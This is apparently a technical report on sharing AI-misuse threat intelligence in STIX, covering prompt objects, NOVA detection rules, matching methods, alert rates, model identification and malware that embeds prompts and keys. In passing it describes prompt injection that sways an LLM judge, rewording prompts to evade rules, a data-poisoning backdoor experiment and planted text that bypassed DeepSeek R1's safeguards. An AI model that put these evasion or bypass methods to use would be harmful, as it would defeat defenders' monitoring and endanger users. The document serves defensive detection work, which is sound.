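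One of Greenwood's example records, from November 2025, shows how conversion can change a record's meaning. Nobody had rated the record, so its average score was zero. The method copies that score into STIX's confidence field, so software that uses the Admiralty scale would show the unrated indicator as "Improbable". The record also gives "anonymous researcher" as its threat actor, and the method would turn this researcher into a threat-actor object. Greenwood calls the work a minimal proof of concept, and both faults would be easy to fix, but an automatic import would repeat them in every similar record.

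OpenCTI, Filigran's threat-intelligence platform, has a connector that imports PromptIntel records. According to Filigran's *PromptIntel*, the connector creates an AI-Prompt observable for each record and an indicator that matches its exact text. When the record includes a NOVA rule, the connector also adds a sighting and a second indicator for the rule. A team that counts sightings should therefore check whether each one came from live traffic or only from the import.

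The connector takes the prompt object from a design on paper to a product that security teams can install, though its existence doesn't show how many of them use it. OpenCTI's patterns use the same type and property names as Greenwood's, which should make it easier to exchange them. The surrounding conventions have already drifted apart:

| Choice | dogesec's first design | dogesec's PromptIntel method | OpenCTI connector |
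|---|---|---|---|
| What the indicator matches | Exact text | NOVA rule | Exact text, plus a separate indicator for any NOVA rule |
| Link from indicator to prompt | Only through the pattern | "detects" | "based-on" |
| Form of the category label | "iopc.prompt_manipulation" | "categories.abuse" | Derived from "manipulation", "abuse", "patterns" or "outputs" |
| Source of the confidence or score | The analyst | Average user rating | Severity and user ratings |

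A search for "based-on" links would miss the records made with dogesec's method, and a search for one style of label would miss records that use another. Neither link follows the standard's list of relationships, in which "based-on" runs from an indicator to observed data rather than directly to an observable. STIX permits such additions, but the people using them have to agree on what they mean.

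### When the recipient doesn't know the type

Suppose a developer sends a bank a bundle that contains an ai-prompt object, an indicator that matches it, and the domain of a fake recruitment site. The bank's software does not recognize the ai-prompt type. The standard makes support for extensions optional, and it allows the software either to refuse to process the content or to ignore the extension and continue processing.

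If the bank's software rejects the prompt, the bank could lose the domain as well, even though the software supports domains. If the software ignores the prompt, the bank keeps the domain and probably the indicator, but the indicator's pattern will never match anything because it refers to a kind of data the software doesn't collect. The bank may not notice, and STIX doesn't automatically notify the developer that the prompt was lost.

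A developer can reduce the damage by sending prompts in a separate bundle. This loses no information, because the relationships between objects do not depend on which bundle contains them.

Under the OASIS policy, a validator that cannot find an extension's schema must accept any use of that extension by default, so it could miss a misspelt field in an ai-prompt object. In stix2, a Python library for reading and writing STIX, creating an object from an extension does not register the new type, so the programmer has to register it separately.

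In an October 2020 discussion of the extension mechanism on an OASIS mailing list, one participant objected to offering more than one way to extend objects. The participant warned that vendors would support different methods, and that two products could again follow the standard and still be unable to communicate, as had happened with the first version of STIX. The final text nevertheless allows added fields in two places.

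### Cisco's broader proposal

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending STIX much further. It would add fields and vocabularies to STIX and TAXII based on the networking company Cisco's classification of AI threats, which has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Existing sharing systems could then carry reports of prompt injection or of attempts to corrupt a model's training data.

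Greenwood published a schema that others could use, starting from a single field. Cisco began with the vocabulary, and its December 2025 report presents the STIX extension as part of a vision for standardisation but does not define an object or a schema. Cisco's categories would still be useful because they specify the type of harm, which the IoPC labels do not, with separate entries for scams, malware, disinformation and biological weapons.

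Much of the record needs no extension to STIX. Indicators and attack patterns already have a field for references to outside catalogues, which holds the catalogue's name and the entry's code. A team could use it to cite Cisco's classification, but would need to say which edition it was using, because the codes are not yet stable. In the main text of Cisco's report, for example, code AITech-1.3 means prompt injection across several agents, but in the appendix it means goal manipulation.

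## Matching prompts by wording and by meaning

A developer can send an ai-prompt object to other companies, but they still need a way to find similar requests in their own logs. The simplest indicator for the job-advert request has this pattern:

```
[ai-prompt:value = 'Rewrite this job advert in professional English.']
```

Exact matching finds a prompt only if every character is the same. It misses a rewording such as "Please rewrite this job advert in professional English", the same request in French, and a copy with an extra space in the middle.

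Two prompts can look identical on screen and still not match. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. OASIS requires the equals sign to compare the underlying numbers and forbids software from converting one form into the other first. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025), a summary of Roccia's work, includes a clean-up step between collecting prompts and matching them. A company could use that step to remove invisible characters and repeated spaces, but it would then need to know that the sender had cleaned the shared text in the same way.

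Exact matching still suits the fixed prompts that software sends, because a prompt several hundred words long is very unlikely to appear in an honest user's message by chance. But the text around the prompt changes between requests, so a pattern that has to match the whole request will miss it.

### Wildcards and regular expressions

STIX patterns have two operators for partial matches. LIKE accepts wildcards, so a pattern can require a fixed passage and allow anything before or after it. MATCHES accepts regular expressions, a compact notation for describing sets of strings:

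```
[ai-prompt:value MATCHES '(?i)(rewrite|polish|improve).{0,40}job (advert|posting)']
```

This pattern ignores capitalization and matches one of three verbs, followed by at most 40 other characters and then "job advert" or "job posting". It catches "Could you polish the job posting below?" but not "Make this vacancy notice sound native". The pattern's author can add more words, but each one also matches more prompts from honest employers, and nobody can list every wording in every language.

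For both operators, OASIS requires software to convert text to a standard Unicode form, so an "é" stored as one character matches an "é" stored as an "e" plus an accent. This conversion does not help when someone replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

A pattern can also require repetition, such as fifty matches within an hour, which would help distinguish a script from a person. But it cannot require that all fifty came from one account, because the ai-prompt object has no account field and STIX's pattern language cannot follow the separate relationship objects that link a prompt to an account.

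Mistakes in a pattern are easy to miss. In its guide to STIX patterns, dogesec tests one that begins with "domain" and gets "no match", as intended. But the correct type name is "domain-name", so the pattern would have found nothing even if the domain had been in the data. A company that stores "ai-prompt" objects would likewise get "no match" from a pattern written for "llm-prompt", even if the prompt were in its data.

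### Fuzzy hashes

A fuzzy hash is a short digest that, unlike an ordinary hash, is similar for similar files. One kind, ssdeep, divides a file into pieces and hashes each piece, so an edit in one paragraph leaves most of the digest unchanged.

OASIS includes ssdeep and another fuzzy hash, TLSH, in its list of hash algorithms, and a file or artifact object can hold either. STIX's operators can test whether two digests are equal but cannot measure how much they differ. The recipient needs separate software for that and has to choose how large a difference to accept.

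*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests adapting such hashes to find modified copies of AI models and datasets. The hashes would also suit misuse evidence such as the doctrine files that influence operations reused almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions. They are much less useful for a one-sentence prompt, because one new word changes a large part of the text. They also fail to match thorough paraphrases of any length, because they compare characters rather than meaning.

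### Similarity of meaning

Software usually compares the meanings of texts by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, the small open model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns a sentence into 384 numbers.

Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, *a* and *b*:

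```
cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Here |a| is the length of the arrow a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A model that used only two numbers per prompt might represent the job-advert request as (3, 4), a reworded version as (4, 3) and a question about the weather as (4, −3). All three arrows have length 5. The cosine between the two job-advert requests is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96, and the cosine between the first request and the weather question is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0.

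To catch rewordings, a company can embed a reference sentence and each incoming prompt, and raise an alert when their cosine similarity reaches a chosen threshold. This can catch "Make this vacancy notice sound native" even though it shares hardly any words with the original. It may also catch a French version, if the embedding model places French and English sentences with the same meaning close together.

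A similarity threshold cannot separate two people who ask for the same thing. For example, a scammer and an honest employer may send exactly the same sentence, and the cosine similarity of two identical prompts is always 1.

### A language model as judge

The most flexible method is to give the prompt to a language model along with a question, such as "Does this prompt ask for help deceiving job seekers?" The model can use details that are lost in a similarity score, such as the advert asking applicants to pay for their own background check. If the text contains no such clue, the model has no better basis than the other methods for classifying the advert as a scam.

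The judge is much slower than a regular expression. captain-hook's *LLM Hooks*, the documentation for a small tool that checks AI transcripts, notes that the judge can delay each evaluation by two to five seconds, while a regular expression is effectively instant. At that speed, a billion messages would take 63 to 158 years to process one at a time. Many machines can share the work, but the company still pays for every call.

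The tool therefore allows tests that need little compute to run first. If a keyword filter passed only one message in a thousand to the judge, the same billion messages would need between 23 and 58 days of processing. However, a paraphrase that avoids the keywords would never reach the judge.

Unlike a regular expression, a judge can also be swayed by instructions that the suspect writes for it in the prompt. For example, the suspect may claim that the message is part of an approved test.

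| Method | What the sender shares | What the recipient needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The full text | A STIX pattern matcher that supports ai-prompt | Reveals the prompt and misses rewordings |
| Regular expression | Telling words and their order | The same | Analysts must keep adding wordings |
| Fuzzy hash | A short digest | Hashing software and a distance limit | Works poorly on short texts |
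| Embedding similarity | A reference sentence and a threshold | An embedding model | The threshold needs tuning |
| Language model as judge | A question | A language model | Slow, and may send customers' prompts to another company |

### Inside a NOVA rule

Roccia's NOVA combines three of these methods: keywords, embeddings and a judge. Its rules borrow their layout from YARA, the language that security teams use to describe malware files. This invented rule is for the recruitment scam:

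```
rule FakeRecruiterAdvert
{
    meta:
        description = "Requests to polish fraudulent job adverts"
        severity = "medium"

    keywords:
        $advert = /job (advert|posting|offer)/i

    semantics:
        $polish = "make a fake job offer look genuine" (0.5)

    llm:
        $deceive = "Does this prompt ask for help deceiving job seekers?" (0.7)

    condition:
        keywords.$advert and (semantics.$polish or llm.$deceive)
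}
```

The "meta" part describes the rule for human readers. The keywords can be plain text or regular expressions. The "semantics" part contains a reference sentence and its similarity threshold, and the "llm" part contains a question for the judge. The condition combines the results, so this rule fires when the prompt mentions a job advert and either the semantic test or the LLM test succeeds.

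The two numbers in brackets measure different things. In skill-veil, a separate program that runs NOVA rules, the first is the lowest cosine similarity that counts as a match, and the second is the lowest confidence at which the judge's answer counts. For the similarity threshold, skill-veil's developers describe 0.1 as broad, 0.35 as balanced and 0.9 as strict.

How well a rule catches paraphrased prompts depends mainly on its condition. The invented rule misses "vacancy notice" because its condition requires a keyword match, whatever the results of the other two tests. The PromptIntel rule in Greenwood's post for dogesec has the same limitation, although Greenwood argues there that NOVA rules still fire when attackers reword their prompts. The rule detects requests for code that would let someone control a computer remotely. Its embedding and judge matter only if the prompt contains the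 word "socket", a programmer's term for one end of a network connection, and a word from each of two further groups.

A comment in the rule shows that somebody added one of those groups later, probably to reduce false alarms. The last "and" in the condition joins the keywords to the other two tests. Replacing it with "or" would catch more rewordings but also cause more false alarms, and could mean running the judge on every prompt that fails the keyword test.

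The recipient's software may not run all three tests. In skill-veil, the embedding model and the judge are optional. If one is missing, or the call to the judge fails, the program treats that test as false and continues. The invented rule could still fire with either the embedding model or the judge, but never with keywords alone. skill-veil lists the tests it skipped, so an operator can at least tell whether a rule found no matches or wasn't working.

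### Sending the rule in an indicator

A sender can put the invented rule in an indicator by naming NOVA in the "pattern_type" field. The relevant fields would look like this, with the rule shortened:

```json
"pattern_type": "nova",
"pattern_version": "0.1.3",
"pattern": "rule FakeRecruiterAdvert { ... }"
```

OASIS's list of pattern languages contains STIX, Sigma, Snort, Suricata, YARA and Perl-compatible regular expressions. NOVA is not on the list, but the list is open, so the standard permits other values. Filigran's OpenCTI connector also uses "nova", so the two designs share that convention.

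Greenwood argues that STIX should describe and transport detections while a specialised engine performs them, because natural language needs interpretation and STIX patterns only compare values. This division of labour is reasonable, and security teams already rely on it when they send YARA rules inside indicators. But Greenwood's criticism of STIX patterns is too broad, because Greenwood considers only exact matching. STIX also supports regular expressions, which could express the whole keyword part of a NOVA rule.

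OASIS requires conforming software to support STIX patterns but not any other language, so a recipient without NOVA can only store a NOVA rule and show it to an analyst. A sender could therefore include a second indicator with a STIX regular expression for the same prompts. It would catch fewer rewordings, but more companies could run it.

### The same rule on different models

A YARA rule returns the same result for the same file wherever it runs. STIX can also deliver a NOVA rule intact, but its results depend on models that the rule does not include.

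Suppose the author's embedding model scores rewordings of the job-advert request around 0.6 and unrelated messages around 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them well. If the recipient's model scores rewordings 0.9 and unrelated messages 0.7, the same threshold would match both. Elastic, which sells search software, cautions that some models produce tightly clustered scores and that its own ELSER model produces scores with no upper limit, so a fixed threshold does not suit every model.

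Sharing the embedding instead of the reference sentence would hide the wording, but it would tie the recipient to one model. Gravwell, which makes software for searching logs, requires customers to search with the same model that processed the log entries. If two models produce embeddings of different lengths, a search fails or, with one setting, lets every entry through. The OffSecML wiki links to a collection of jailbreaks for the prompt scanner Vigil, and the collection's title includes the model name all-MiniLM-L6-v2. NOVA avoids incompatible embeddings by sharing the sentence as text. The recipient's own model then embeds both the sentence and the prompts, although the threshold may still be wrong for that model.

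The judge's answers are even harder to reproduce. skill-veil sends NOVA's questions to whichever language model the operator has set up, so two recipients of the same rule may use models from different companies. Even if a recipient never changes its settings, the answers can change when the provider updates the model, and a confidence of 0.7 may not mean the same thing after the update as it did before.

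The STIX "pattern_version" field is a partial remedy. For languages without a formal specification, OASIS recommends entering the software version on which the author knows the pattern works. The version could matter here because fr0gger, in *NOVA*, still describes the software as a beta release with possible bugs and incomplete features. Greenwood's template omits the field, which in any case has no place for the embedding model or the judge. A sender would have to name those in the rule's "meta" part, the indicator's description or an extension.

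A more useful addition would be a small set of test prompts, some that should trigger the rule and some harmless ones that come close to triggering it. The recipient could run them after every model update and adjust its thresholds. The sender could write the prompts from scratch, so they need not expose a customer's words.

Variation between recipients can make rules harder to evade. The project publishes its engine and a collection of rules on GitHub under the name Nova Hunting. An attacker can download them and reword a prompt until no rule matches, much as GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware until no security product detected it. But a wording that gets past the attacker's copy may still trigger the rule at a company with a different embedding model or judge.

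### What the test sets can measure

Whether a rule is worth running depends on its catch rate, the share of the campaign's messages it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of all other messages it flags. Greenwood argues that NOVA rules still work when prompts are paraphrased, but gives neither rate. The rules in Roccia's post at the AI Incident Database match Roccia's own guesses at attackers' prompts. A rule's success on its author's own examples is little evidence that it will catch other people's wording, and no evidence about how often it will flag honest users' messages.

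Independent test sets exist, but they vary greatly in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues list more than a dozen and give ratings from the security company HiddenLayer for most of them. These five show the range:

| Test set | Contents | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifire Prompt Injections Benchmark | 5,000 prompts, 60% of them harmless | Recommended |
| Prompt Injection Safety Dataset | 10,000 test prompts, including direct requests for harm | Recommended |
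| Deepset Prompt Injections | 662 prompts in English, German and French | Use with caution |
| HackAPrompt | 602,000 prompts without labels | Not recommended |
| Prompt Injection Malignant | 199 jailbreaks, 129 of them paraphrases | Not rated |

Most of these collections contain prompt injections and jailbreaks, so a detector can do well on them and still miss a scammer's polite request for better English. Only the Malignant set separates paraphrases from original prompts, and it is small. If a detector caught 116 of the 129 paraphrases, or 90%, its true catch rate on similar prompts could plausibly be between about 84% and 94%. The result would also overstate the detector's performance if its developers had trained it on the 70 originals.

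The false-alarm rate is even harder to establish. The Qualifire set has about 3,000 harmless prompts. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on them, by the usual statistical rule its true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. These messages would also have to resemble the recipient's own traffic, because a recruitment agency's customers, for example, send far more job adverts than a hospital's.

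### 900 hits among 100,900 alerts

These small percentages matter because misuse is rare compared with ordinary use. In an illustrative case, 1,000 of one billion messages belong to a campaign, and a rule catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the rest. Most of the test sets above could not confirm a false alarm rate that low.

The rule finds 900 of the 1,000 messages. It also flags about 100,000 of the other 999,999,000, or 0.01%. Analysts therefore receive about 100,900 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct. At two minutes per alert, one person working a 40-hour week would need about 84 weeks to read them all.

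Catching more of the campaign's messages would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the rule caught all of them, only 1,000 of 101,000 alerts would be real, still about one in a hundred. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 1.1 million.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their prompts are attacks. A rule with the same 90% catch rate and a much worse false-alarm rate of 1% would raise about 1,800 correct alerts and 30 false ones on Qualifire's 5,000 prompts, so more than 98% of its alerts would be right. On the billion messages, it would raise about ten million false alarms and the same 900 correct alerts.

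A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a judge keeps 95% of the real hits and dismisses 99% of the false ones. Analysts would then see 855 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, which is a manageable list. These figures hold only if the judge is as accurate on flagged messages as on others. In practice, flagged messages are the hardest to judge, because an honest advert that looks enough like a scam to be flagged by the first test may well mislead the judge too.

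Matching by wording, though near the bottom of the ladder, can therefore be the best choice for a large developer. A wildcard pattern can find a long fixed prompt from an attacker's software with little computation and almost no false alarms, even among a billion messages. Rules about meaning are easier to use where there are fewer messages. If a bank's staff send 100,000 messages a month to an AI assistant, a rule with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of them wrongly, and one analyst could read those in twenty minutes.

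A large developer can also count alerts per account before anyone reads them. If the campaign's 900 hits came from 29 accounts, the number that the Bangladeshi operator used, they would average about 31 each, while most honest users who triggered a false alarm would have one. Counting helps much less against an operator who spreads the work over thousands of accounts.

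## Identifying the model involved

A company that receives a shared prompt will want to know which AI model the attacker sent it to. If the company runs the same model, it may want to test the prompt that day. The prompt may have no effect on another model, or even on a later version of the same one.

The bank could identify a malicious file by its hash, but users of a hosted model such as Claude or Gemini have no file to hash. They see only the answers, and the only statement of what produced them is a name that the developer or a reseller chose. Even an accurate name leaves out much of what shaped the answer:

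| Layer | Example | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google | Anyone who sees the address or key, unless a relay hides it |
| Model family | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The user and the developer |
| Dated version | gpt-4-0613 | The developer, and users who request it by name |
| Alias | gemini-1.5-flash-latest | Anyone who reads the request |
| System prompt | The persona in a dating app | The app's operator and the developer |
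| Tools and agent software | Hexstrike, a framework for automated hacking | The operator, and the developer in part |
| Safeguards in force | A classifier for dangerous biology | The developer |
| Parent model | The open model that someone fine-tuned | Whoever trained the new model |

An alias is a name that the model's developer points at whichever version is current. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malware family that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in June 2025, requests "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", so the malware keeps working when Google retires a version. Two copies of the same malware, run six months apart, could therefore get their code from different models. Google can look up which version was used, but a security team that has only the malware cannot tell from the alias.

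A relay can hide even which company developed the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that a Chinese-linked group targeting governments in South and Southeast Asia used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Some Moonshot customers' requests secretly went to Claude, so any record those customers made would name the wrong developer.

The agent software may matter more to a defender than the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks to work at machine speed. An attacker who switches such a framework to another model may keep the same tools and habits on a victim's network.

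A model's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google strengthened its classifiers and the model itself so that Gemini would refuse requests like PROMPTFLUX's. A record that names the model but omits the date could mislead anyone who tries to reproduce the result.

### The label "GPT-4"

The November 2025 PromptIntel record that dogesec converted to STIX has only one model field, which contains "GPT-4". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and followed it with several dated versions. People used them through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Microsoft's cloud, each with its own system prompt and filters. The label doesn't distinguish between these versions or services. It also doesn't show whether an attacker used GPT-4, the contributor tested the prompt on it, or somebody guessed.

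The conversion loses more information because dogesec's template copies only the first entry in the list of models. It turns that entry into a text label, "model_labels.GPT-4", on the indicator that carries the NOVA rule. A recipient could easily think the label names the language model to use as the rule's judge.

The same record lists the hashes of six malware files. An analyst who obtained the files could search them for the exact model name and the address they contact, which would be better evidence than the label.

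### The software object

OASIS defines a STIX cyber-observable object for software but not for AI models. The software object requires a name and can hold a vendor, a version and a list of languages. These fields can describe a hosted model without any extension, for example with "GPT-4" as the name, "OpenAI" as the vendor and "gpt-4-0613" as the version.

Two further fields hold codes from software catalogues, and neither suits a hosted model. The first is for a Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) entry. According to the object's documentation on MetaCPAN, a directory of Perl software, the entry must come from the official dictionary of the US National Vulnerability Database, so a developer can't create its own code when it releases a model. The second field is for a software identification tag. *Concise Software Identification Tags* explains that this tag is added to a computer when someone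 installs the software. Users don't install Claude's weights on their computers, so there is no tag to read.

The object's identifier depends on its name, vendor, version and the two codes, so "GPT-4" and "gpt-4" become separate objects. Details in an extension don't affect the identifier. If two companies record the same name, vendor and version but different details about how the attacker used the model, both objects get the same identifier, and one company's details may overwrite the other's when someone combines the graphs. Details of a particular incident therefore belong in another object.

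### Hashes of open weights

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can hash the files. If two people get the same hash, they have the same file.

A different hash proves much less than a matching one, because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) slightly shifts many of the weights, which produces an unrelated hash. Even the fuzzy hashes that Krawczyk and colleagues suggested may fail to match a fine-tuned model to the original, because fine-tuning can change bytes throughout the file.

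Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, also changes the hash. Suppose a model has four weights: 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 0.88. One simple four-bit method divides them by 0.88/7, or about 0.126, and rounds the results to 1, −4, 2 and 7. Multiplying these integers by the same factor gives about 0.13, −0.50, 0.25 and 0.88. The cosine similarity between the original and recovered weights is about 0.998, so someone with both sets can still see that they are related. The same comparison can link many fine-tuned models to their originals, as long as the investigator has both sets of weights and their layouts match.

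A matching hash can also be misleading, because people often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. The weights file still matches the developer's copy, but the model behaves differently when the adapter is loaded.

Comparing weight files will not reveal which teacher model a student was distilled from, because the student has its own weights, perhaps in a different number and arrangement.

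Without a hash, investigators often have only the name that somebody gave the file. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a scan of about 4,500 AI servers on the public internet. One was running a model whose name included "llama3.3-8b", "uncensored" and "claude-4.5-opus-high-reasoning". The name suggests a Llama model that was trained on Claude's answers and had its refusals removed, but whoever uploads a model can call it anything.

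A model's name can still be a good indicator of an attack, even when it doesn't identify the model. On 14 servers in the scan, attackers had loaded models under names that marked an automated break-in campaign, such as those beginning with "nuclei-rce". The underlying model appears to have been a small public one for Italian, which the attackers used only to confirm that their exploit worked.

### Bills of materials

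A software bill of materials lists the components of a product, so that its users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. CycloneDX and SPDX are the main formats. CycloneDX 1.5, released in 2023, added a component type for machine-learning models. An entry can give the model's supplier, version, hashes, architecture, training data and the models it descends from. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added an AI profile with fields for training and known limitations, and relationships that connect a model to its ancestors and datasets.

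Both formats describe lineage in far more detail than STIX does. A STIX indicator can refer to a bill of materials by its address and hash, so there is little reason to copy all their lineage fields into STIX.

A bill of materials lists only what its author declared. The bill for a recruitment app may list the model that the app normally calls, but not the one that answered a particular request. A criminal who fine-tunes an open model has no reason to publish a bill.

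Even an honest author may not know what is in the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that an attacker can poison training data without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that later let users bypass DeepSeek R1's safeguards. Lineage is useful here because anyone running a model derived from R1 would have reason to test it for the same bypass.

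### Fingerprints in the answers

When nobody can inspect the weights, an investigator can try to identify a model by its behaviour. The usual method is to send the unknown service a fixed set of questions many times and compare its answers with those of known models.

For example, suppose model A answers "blue" 60% of the time when someone asks for a colour, and model B does so 30% of the time. If the unknown service answers "blue" 12 times out of 20, that result is about 47 times as likely from A as from B ((0.6/0.3)¹² × (0.4/0.7)⁸). A few dozen such questions can clearly separate two candidates.

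The calculation only compares the candidates the investigator included. If the service runs model C but the only candidates are A and B, A may still score far higher than B. A system prompt can change the answers, and a fine-tuned or distilled model may answer much like its parent. The investigator also needs access to the service while the attacker is still using the same model.

After an attack, investigators may have only the text or code the model produced. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found numbered citation markers inside malware that match those DeepSeek adds when it searches the web. In a subset its analysts reviewed by hand, more than half the files had names beginning "deepseek_". The markers are stronger evidence than the filenames, because anyone can choose a filename. Arctic Wolf also notes that a model leaves the same marks whether its user is a government hacker or a beginner,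 so they are of little help in identifying the user.

Often the traces in an artifact show only that some AI model was involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and found textbook-style comments and an invented severity score. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped. It did not believe the model was Gemini, but it did not name another.

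### A proposal about a different kind of model

At the MobiSec conference in December 2025, Kim and Kim, in *A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models*, suggested three ways to put AI model information into STIX:

- extra fields on an existing object, such as an indicator, for the model's ID, name and score
- a new "x-ai-model" object, which adds the version and the features the model used
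- an extension to a cyber-observable such as a file, with the model's name, version, input and features

Kim and Kim's proposal covers the models that defenders use to detect attacks. If a classifier at the bank flags the invoice program, the proposed fields would record which classifier flagged it and why. The proposal has no field for a model that an attacker misused, and Kim and Kim leave testing the design against the STIX standard to later work.

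The designs could still be adapted, but a field called "model_name" would then be ambiguous. One indicator could involve the model the attacker used, the classifier that flagged the prompt and the language model that evaluates a NOVA rule. A shared schema would have to record each model's role.

### Malware that contains prompts and keys

Malware that calls a language model while it runs is the easiest case for STIX, because the evidence is in a file. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* argues that such malware needs access to a model and instructions for it, both of which are hard to hide. PromptLock, a university's proof-of-concept ransomware, is one example. According to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), it is a small program that contains plain-language prompts instead of attack code, and a model writes the code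 on each victim's computer.

Five other cases show how much the files reveal about the model:

| Malware | Model named in the code | Other contents | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | The address of an OpenAI service since retired | None found |
| PROMPTFLUX | gemini-1.5-flash-latest | A prompt and a key | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Prompts, and 284 keys across the samples | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
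| QUIETVAULT | None | A prompt for AI tools already on the victim's computer | Attackers have used it |
| PROMPTSPY | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | A prompt and a replaceable key | Google disabled the operator's assets |

These details can help to date a file. MalTerminal calls a service that OpenAI retired in early November 2023, so SentinelLABS concludes that the program was probably written before then. With QUIETVAULT, the model depends on what each victim has installed, so it cannot be identified from the malware alone.

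An API key can indicate which company developed the model. At the time of SentinelLABS's research, Anthropic's keys all began with the same characters, and OpenAI's contained an encoded form of the company's name. SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious uploads, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and many probably contained keys by mistake.

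Fishbein ran a similar search and found 647 keys in 659 files. Only three still worked, all of them Gemini keys in Android apps, apparently left there by careless programmers. Fishbein suspects that developers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them, which would explain why most had stopped working.

A key alone is weak evidence of an attack, but it is useful for linking files. PROMPTSTEAL contained many keys so that it would keep working if some were lost, and SentinelLABS used shared sets of keys to group related samples. Fishbein, citing the security company Splunk, describes PROMPTSTEAL as having no reported keys. The two accounts may concern different samples, so a record of a key should identify the exact file that contained it.

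A shared record should not include a working key in readable form, because any recipient could then use it at the owner's expense. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), theft of model access has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud bills. Whoever finds the key can send it in full to the developer and give everyone else only its hash. A hash protects a key much better than it protects a short prompt, since nobody can guess a long random string.

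Prompts stored in malware can reveal what its author wanted. SentinelLABS extracted prompts from files and had a language model rate how malicious they were, so its analysts could start with the most suspicious. The analysts found tools for breaking into networks and inserting flaws into software. However, the language model would probably have rated HONESTCUE's prompts as harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that one of them would not look malicious outside the malware.

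A model name is equally ordinary on its own, but security teams can combine such clues in a YARA rule:

```
rule GeminiFlashAlias
{
    strings:
        $model = "gemini-1.5-flash-latest"
        $host  = "generativelanguage.googleapis.com"
    condition:
        all of them
}
```

This rule finds files that contain both the alias and the address of Google's model service. It would also match legitimate apps from the same period, so a useful version would add part of the stored prompt or another feature of the malware. MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, lists a rule from July 2026 that searches for references to Gemini and has only one sighting.

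The number of such files depends heavily on what researchers count. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files that triggered its rules for AI-related malware. About 8%, or some 1,800, had code for calling a model while running, and about 7% contained keys. Much of the model use was simple, such as generating names or messages.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found 12 of 405 AI-related samples on computers that its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, protects. The 405 samples included conventional malware with an AI brand in its name, and the report doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. But its data from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTSTEAL, so they cannot show how common model-calling malware became afterwards.

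A model name in the code doesn't prove that the model was used in an attack. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises Unit 42's examination of a data-stealing program that was meant to use GPT-3.5-Turbo, but that part of the program did not work.

Attackers can also adapt. PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini key remotely without updating the malware. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) studies malware that carries its own small model and so needs no key, although defenders could then hash the model file.

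### A minimal set of fields

A record needs five pieces of information about any model, and three more in some cases:

| Field | When to include it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Always | Shows who can check the logs, revoke a key or close an account |
| Exact version | Always, if known | Tells recipients whether they run the same model |
| Name as requested | Always, if known | Preserves aliases and gives defenders a string to search for |
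| Time of use | Always | Lets the developer work out what an alias meant and which safeguards applied |
| Basis for the identification | Always | Separates a developer's log from a filename or a guess |
| Hash of the weights | Open models | Identifies the exact file |
| Parent model | Fine-tuned or distilled models | Shows which related models to test |
| System prompt, tools and agent software | When they affected the result | Lets recipients reproduce the conditions |

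Most of these fit existing STIX objects. The developer and exact version go in a software object, the hash goes in a file object, and a "derived-from" relationship can connect a model to its parent. The requested name and the basis need an extension. Both describe one observation, so they should go in an observed-data object, which already records the time. A record for PROMPTFLUX might contain these lines, with an invented date and invented names for the two new fields:

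```json
"type": "observed-data",
"first_observed": "2025-06-03T00:00:00Z",
"last_observed": "2025-06-03T00:00:00Z",
"number_observed": 1,
"object_refs": ["file--[UUID]", "software--[UUID]"],
"extensions": {
  "extension-definition--[UUID]": {
    "extension_type": "property-extension",
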